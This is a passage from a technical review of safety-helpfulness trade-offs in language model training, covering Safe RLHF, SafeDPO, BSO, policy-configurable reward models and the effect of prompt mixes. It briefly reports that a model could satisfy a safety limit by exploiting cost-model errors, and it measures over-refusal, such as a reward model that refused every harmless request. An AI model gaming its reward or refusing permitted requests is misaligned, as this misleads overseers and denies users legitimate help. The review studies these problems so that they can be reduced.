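However, the search may not need steps as small as 10%. The safety share in Li and colleagues' mixes ranged from 42% to 70%, but unsafe answers stayed between 1.05% and 1.95% and needless refusals between 1% and 5%. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so the differences could be larger on unfamiliar requests. If results change this little elsewhere, a developer could vary all three kinds of data in steps of 25%, which gives only 15 mixes.

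## Setting a safety limit in the training objective

Other methods set the balance between safety and helpfulness in the training objective, so that it depends less on the proportion of safety data. The developer specifies a limit on harm, a margin, or a written policy, and training determines how strongly to favour refusals. This can replace the search for the right proportion of safety data, but the new setting also needs tuning, and the mix of training prompts still affects the result.

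### Limiting average harm

The first of these methods adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split this feedback in two. Annotators ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each answer as harmful or harmless. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $r$, and the harmlessness rankings and labels trained a cost model $c$. If $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, the cost model's loss is

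$$L_c = -\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2c(y_2)\big)$$

The first term teaches the model to rank answers by harm. The other two give the scale a meaningful zero, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. Training then aims to

$$\text{maximize } E[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c] \le d$$

where $E$ is the average over the training prompts and the model's answers, and $d$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept.

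The standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$E[r] - \lambda\,(E[c]-d)$$

Training alternates between improving the model on this combined score and updating the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(E[c]-d)\big)$$

If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. If it is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

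Suppose $d = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ starts at 1. The average cost is 2, so the first update raises $\lambda$ to $1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.2$. The model begins to refuse more, the average cost drops to −3, and the second update lowers $\lambda$ to $1.2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.9$. The table shows how the score $r - \lambda c$ changes for two possible answers to a harmful request: a compliant one with reward 5 and cost 3, and a refusal with reward 1 and cost −1.

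| | $\lambda$ | Compliant answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After the first update | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| After the second update | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

After the first update, the refusal scores higher than the compliant answer, but the second update reverses this because the model is now well within its safety limit.

Dai and colleagues used a slightly different update, which adds to the logarithm of $\lambda$ and so keeps $\lambda$ above zero. With the same numbers, $\lambda$ would become 1.22 and then 0.85.

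After three rounds of training with the method, the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% for Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. The annotators also found the final model much more helpful than the original.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with a search by hand, training models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable weight did. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the value at which $\lambda$ settles should have the same best solution, so a finer search might have closed the gap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

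### The price of the method

Safe RLHF needs a learned cost model in addition to the reward model, and in the paper's experiments the cost model was as large as the language model itself. It also uses reinforcement learning, which is more demanding than supervised fine-tuning because the language model has to generate new answers throughout training. The developer has to run the language model, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, the cost model, and the networks that estimate future rewards and costs.

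Each round also required new human judgments and newly trained reward and cost models. In the second and third rounds, the cost model classified only about 85% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so a language model could meet the limit partly by exploiting the cost model's errors.

Dai and colleagues also had to choose many settings. Between the first and second rounds, they lowered the limit $d$ from 0 to −3, halved the starting value of $\lambda$ and quadrupled its learning rate. They trained on general data from Alpaca to preserve the model's abilities, and reduced the weight on the loss for this data from 8 to 2 and then to 1. At the start of each round, they adjusted the mix of prompts.

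*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

### What an average limit allows

A limit of −3 sounds precise, but it doesn't directly set a rate of harmful answers. For a single answer, the cost model's estimate of the probability that it is harmful is $\sigma(c)$, which is 4.7% at a cost of −3. An average of −3 can hide a much higher rate. If harmful answers cost 5 and harmless ones −5, a model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time has an average cost of

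$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -3$$

and just meets the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), call this problem "safety compensation".

By the same arithmetic, whether the model meets the limit depends on the prompt mix. Suppose the model answers every jailbreak harmfully and every other prompt harmlessly. If jailbreaks make up 20% of the training prompts, the model meets the limit and $\lambda$ stops rising. At 40%, the average cost is −1 and $\lambda$ keeps rising until the model resists more jailbreaks. Adding ordinary prompts therefore makes the limit easier to meet, even though $d$ hasn't changed.

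A developer could reduce this effect by measuring cost only on harmful prompts, or separately for each kind of harm. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that a single safety score can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories, so they give each category of harm its own adaptive margin.

Meeting the limit in training also doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF lacks such a formal guarantee, and proposes a version that enforces the limit with a chosen level of confidence.

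### Building safety into a preference loss

Several later methods avoid reinforcement learning by adapting DPO. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains in two passes. The first uses helpfulness preferences and the usual DPO setting $\beta$, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The second starts from the resulting model and uses safety preferences, with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ lets the second pass move the model further towards safety. The developer chooses $\lambda$ in advance, so SACPO needs no cost model but does not adjust $\lambda$ during training.

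SafeDPO, from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, needs only one pass. Each training pair says which answer is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe one becomes the preferred answer. It then adds a margin $C$ to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)] - C(u_l-u_w)\big)$$

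As in ordinary DPO, $g$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The label $u$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. When both answers are safe, the margin is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. When only the rejected answer is unsafe, the safe answer needs a lead of about $C$ before the training updates shrink. On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety, but "at the cost of conservativeness".

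*BSO* generalizes this loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from a reward that subtracts a penalty $C$ from every unsafe answer. They work out how much more likely the best possible model under this reward would make one answer than the other, then train the real model to match that ratio. The quantity they use is

$$R = \exp\big(-\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)] + C(u_l-u_w)\big)$$

which is large when the model does not yet favour the preferred answer strongly enough. A whole family of losses has the same best solution in theory, and SafeDPO is one member. Leaving out a constant, the version in their main experiments is

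$$L_{\text{BSO}} = \frac14\left(\frac{R^{1+a}}{1+a} - \frac{R^{-a}}{a}\right)$$

where $a$ controls how much extra attention goes to pairs with a large $R$. As well as swapping pairs, they drop those in which both answers are unsafe.

The two losses differ in the weight they give each pair, which determines how strongly the pair changes the model. This weight is $R/(1+R)$ in SafeDPO and $(R^{1+a}+R^{-a})/4$ in BSO. At the start of training, $g$ is zero for every answer, so a pair of safe answers has $R = 1$ and a weight of 0.5 in both methods. With $C = 5$ and $a = 0.2$, a pair with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one has a weight of 0.99 in SafeDPO and about 100 in BSO. SafeDPO's margin can therefore at most double a pair's initial weight, while BSO's can increase it without limit.

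Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public preference dataset, and tested them on about 3,000 more. They compared BSO with SafeDPO, SACPO, Safe RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. BSO had the highest helpfulness score and the highest share of harmless answers on both models, and its lead was larger on the smaller model. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact scores. BSO also ranked first on both measures in a second evaluation of Llama, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge.

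This is encouraging evidence that BSO improves the trade-off, but it comes from two small models and one dataset. The main evaluation used reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, and their scores may reflect preferences similar to those in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger safety training could cause over-refusal, which they did not test separately.

Nguyen and colleagues also had to search for good BSO settings. On Qwen, they tried eight values of $C$ from 5 to 50 and six values of $a$ from 0 to 1, and the best were $C = 30$ and $a = 0.2$. With smaller values of the penalty $C$, the model remained less safe. At $C = 40$ and above, it became less helpful without becoming safer, and at $a = 0.6$ and above, both safety and helpfulness fell sharply. The two scans required training 13 different models, compared with the five mixes that Mou and colleagues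 tested. At about 20 minutes each, the 13 models would take a little over four hours on one H200 GPU.

The formula suggests why results are so sensitive to these settings. With $C = 30$ and $a = 0.2$, a pair of one safe and one unsafe answer starts with a weight of about $10^{15}$. The training code caps the size of each update, which prevents the numbers from exploding, but such a pair would still far outweigh every pair of safe answers in the same batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of safe answers help the model stay helpful. Like the share of safety data in the mix, both settings therefore affect how much the safety pairs count.

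They also warn that the best values can vary with the model, the dataset and the evaluation. A developer who starts with 30 and 0.2 on a new model may have to search again.

### Rewards that follow a written policy

A limit or margin sets how much safety matters, but what counts as unsafe still depends on the labels. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer define this in a written safety policy. The reward model takes the policy, a conversation and its final answer, then gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer complies with the policy.

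To teach the model to follow the policy, they created strict and lenient versions of the same rule. For violence, a strict version might ban several kinds of gore and a lenient one only the worst. They kept a pair only when a statistical test confirmed that the strict version caught nearly everything the lenient one did. The reward model learned to score the same answer lower under the strict rule, with a margin $m$ that the developer sets.

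The reward for training a language model is the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score:

$$\text{reward} = \text{safety} \times \text{helpfulness}$$

When the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, a harmful answer with scores of 0.1 for safety and 5 for helpfulness gets 0.5. A bare refusal with scores of 1 and 2 gets 2, and a careful answer with scores of 0.8 and 4 gets 3.2. Multiplying the scores therefore discourages both harmful answers and empty refusals. It also means that a 10% fall in safety cancels out a rise of about 11% in helpfulness.

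Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning under five policies, including ones for a film company, a language-learning service and a public prosecutor. They compared their reward model with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model. The table shows averages over the five policies, and its last column is the average of the five combined scores, one for each policy.

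| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.731 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.905 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.810 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The configurable model had the best combined score under every policy because the models trained with it were much more helpful. However, they were less safe than those trained with Llama 3.1's scores in all five cases. A prosecutor's office that cared mainly about violations could reasonably prefer the safer model.

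For an Arab publisher's policy, Jiang and colleagues also varied the weight of the safety score to trace a Pareto frontier between safety and helpfulness. The configurable model's frontier was better throughout, so a developer could get more helpfulness for the same safety, or more safety for the same helpfulness. This is stronger evidence than the combined score because it doesn't depend on a single weighting of safety against helpfulness, but it covers only one policy. The developer still has to choose a point on the frontier by setting the weight of the safety score.

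A developer can change the policy without training a new reward model, which could save work when safety rules change, but still has to retrain the language model. The effect of a change also depends on how the policy is worded. Under a strict policy, the reward model flagged 84.3% of answers that broke a particular rule. Deleting the rule lowered this by only 12.5 percentage points, apparently because the reward model still applied some safety criteria that weren't in the policy. Replacing the rule with an explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points.

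### The prompt mix still matters

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, measured the effect of the prompt mix at OpenAI. They broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true of an answer, and the total reward was

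$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

They chose the weights $w_i$ automatically so that the total reward ranked sample answers in the right order. This took a few minutes on a laptop.

In a human evaluation, the trained model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety judgments scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. Only 70 of the test requests called for a refusal, so the difference in safety is less certain than the difference in needless refusals.

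Even with these detailed rewards, the mix of prompts affected the outcome. By default, training used about as many prompts that the model should refuse as prompts it should answer. Mu and colleagues found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal when they changed that ratio. When they included a larger share of their safety-related prompts, some of which the model should answer, safety generally improved and over-refusal rose slightly.

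A reward cannot make the data mix irrelevant, because giving one kind of prompt more weight has the same average effect as including more of it, as with the loss weights in FastMix. Raising the share of prompts to refuse from 50% to 67% has the same effect on the balance as doubling the reward on them. A developer can therefore tune either the mix or the reward weights, but changing one changes the best value of the other. In practice, multiplying all the hand-set weights by ten reduced unsafe answers from 3.8% to 1.4% and raised needless refusals from 9.7% to 12.3%.

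The balance of a reward model's training data also matters. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human judgments refused every harmless request in their test. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added a low-ranked refusal for every harmless prompt, which fixed an imbalance that changing the safety share alone would have left in place.

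Recent evidence on the prompt mix is limited. The experiments on BSO and the configurable reward model used a fixed set of prompts for each model or policy. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed set, and trained with separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. It found that these two rewards conflicted throughout training, whereas conflicts in some tool-use tasks faded quickly.

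Their remedy is to ignore answers that score above average on one reward and below average on the other. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the average reward from 5.60 to 5.70. But the training prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. When a request is clearly harmful, complying is usually helpful but unsafe, and refusing is the reverse. The filter would discard both answers, so the model might learn little about when to refuse. Repeating the experiment with different shares of harmful prompts would show how serious this problem is.
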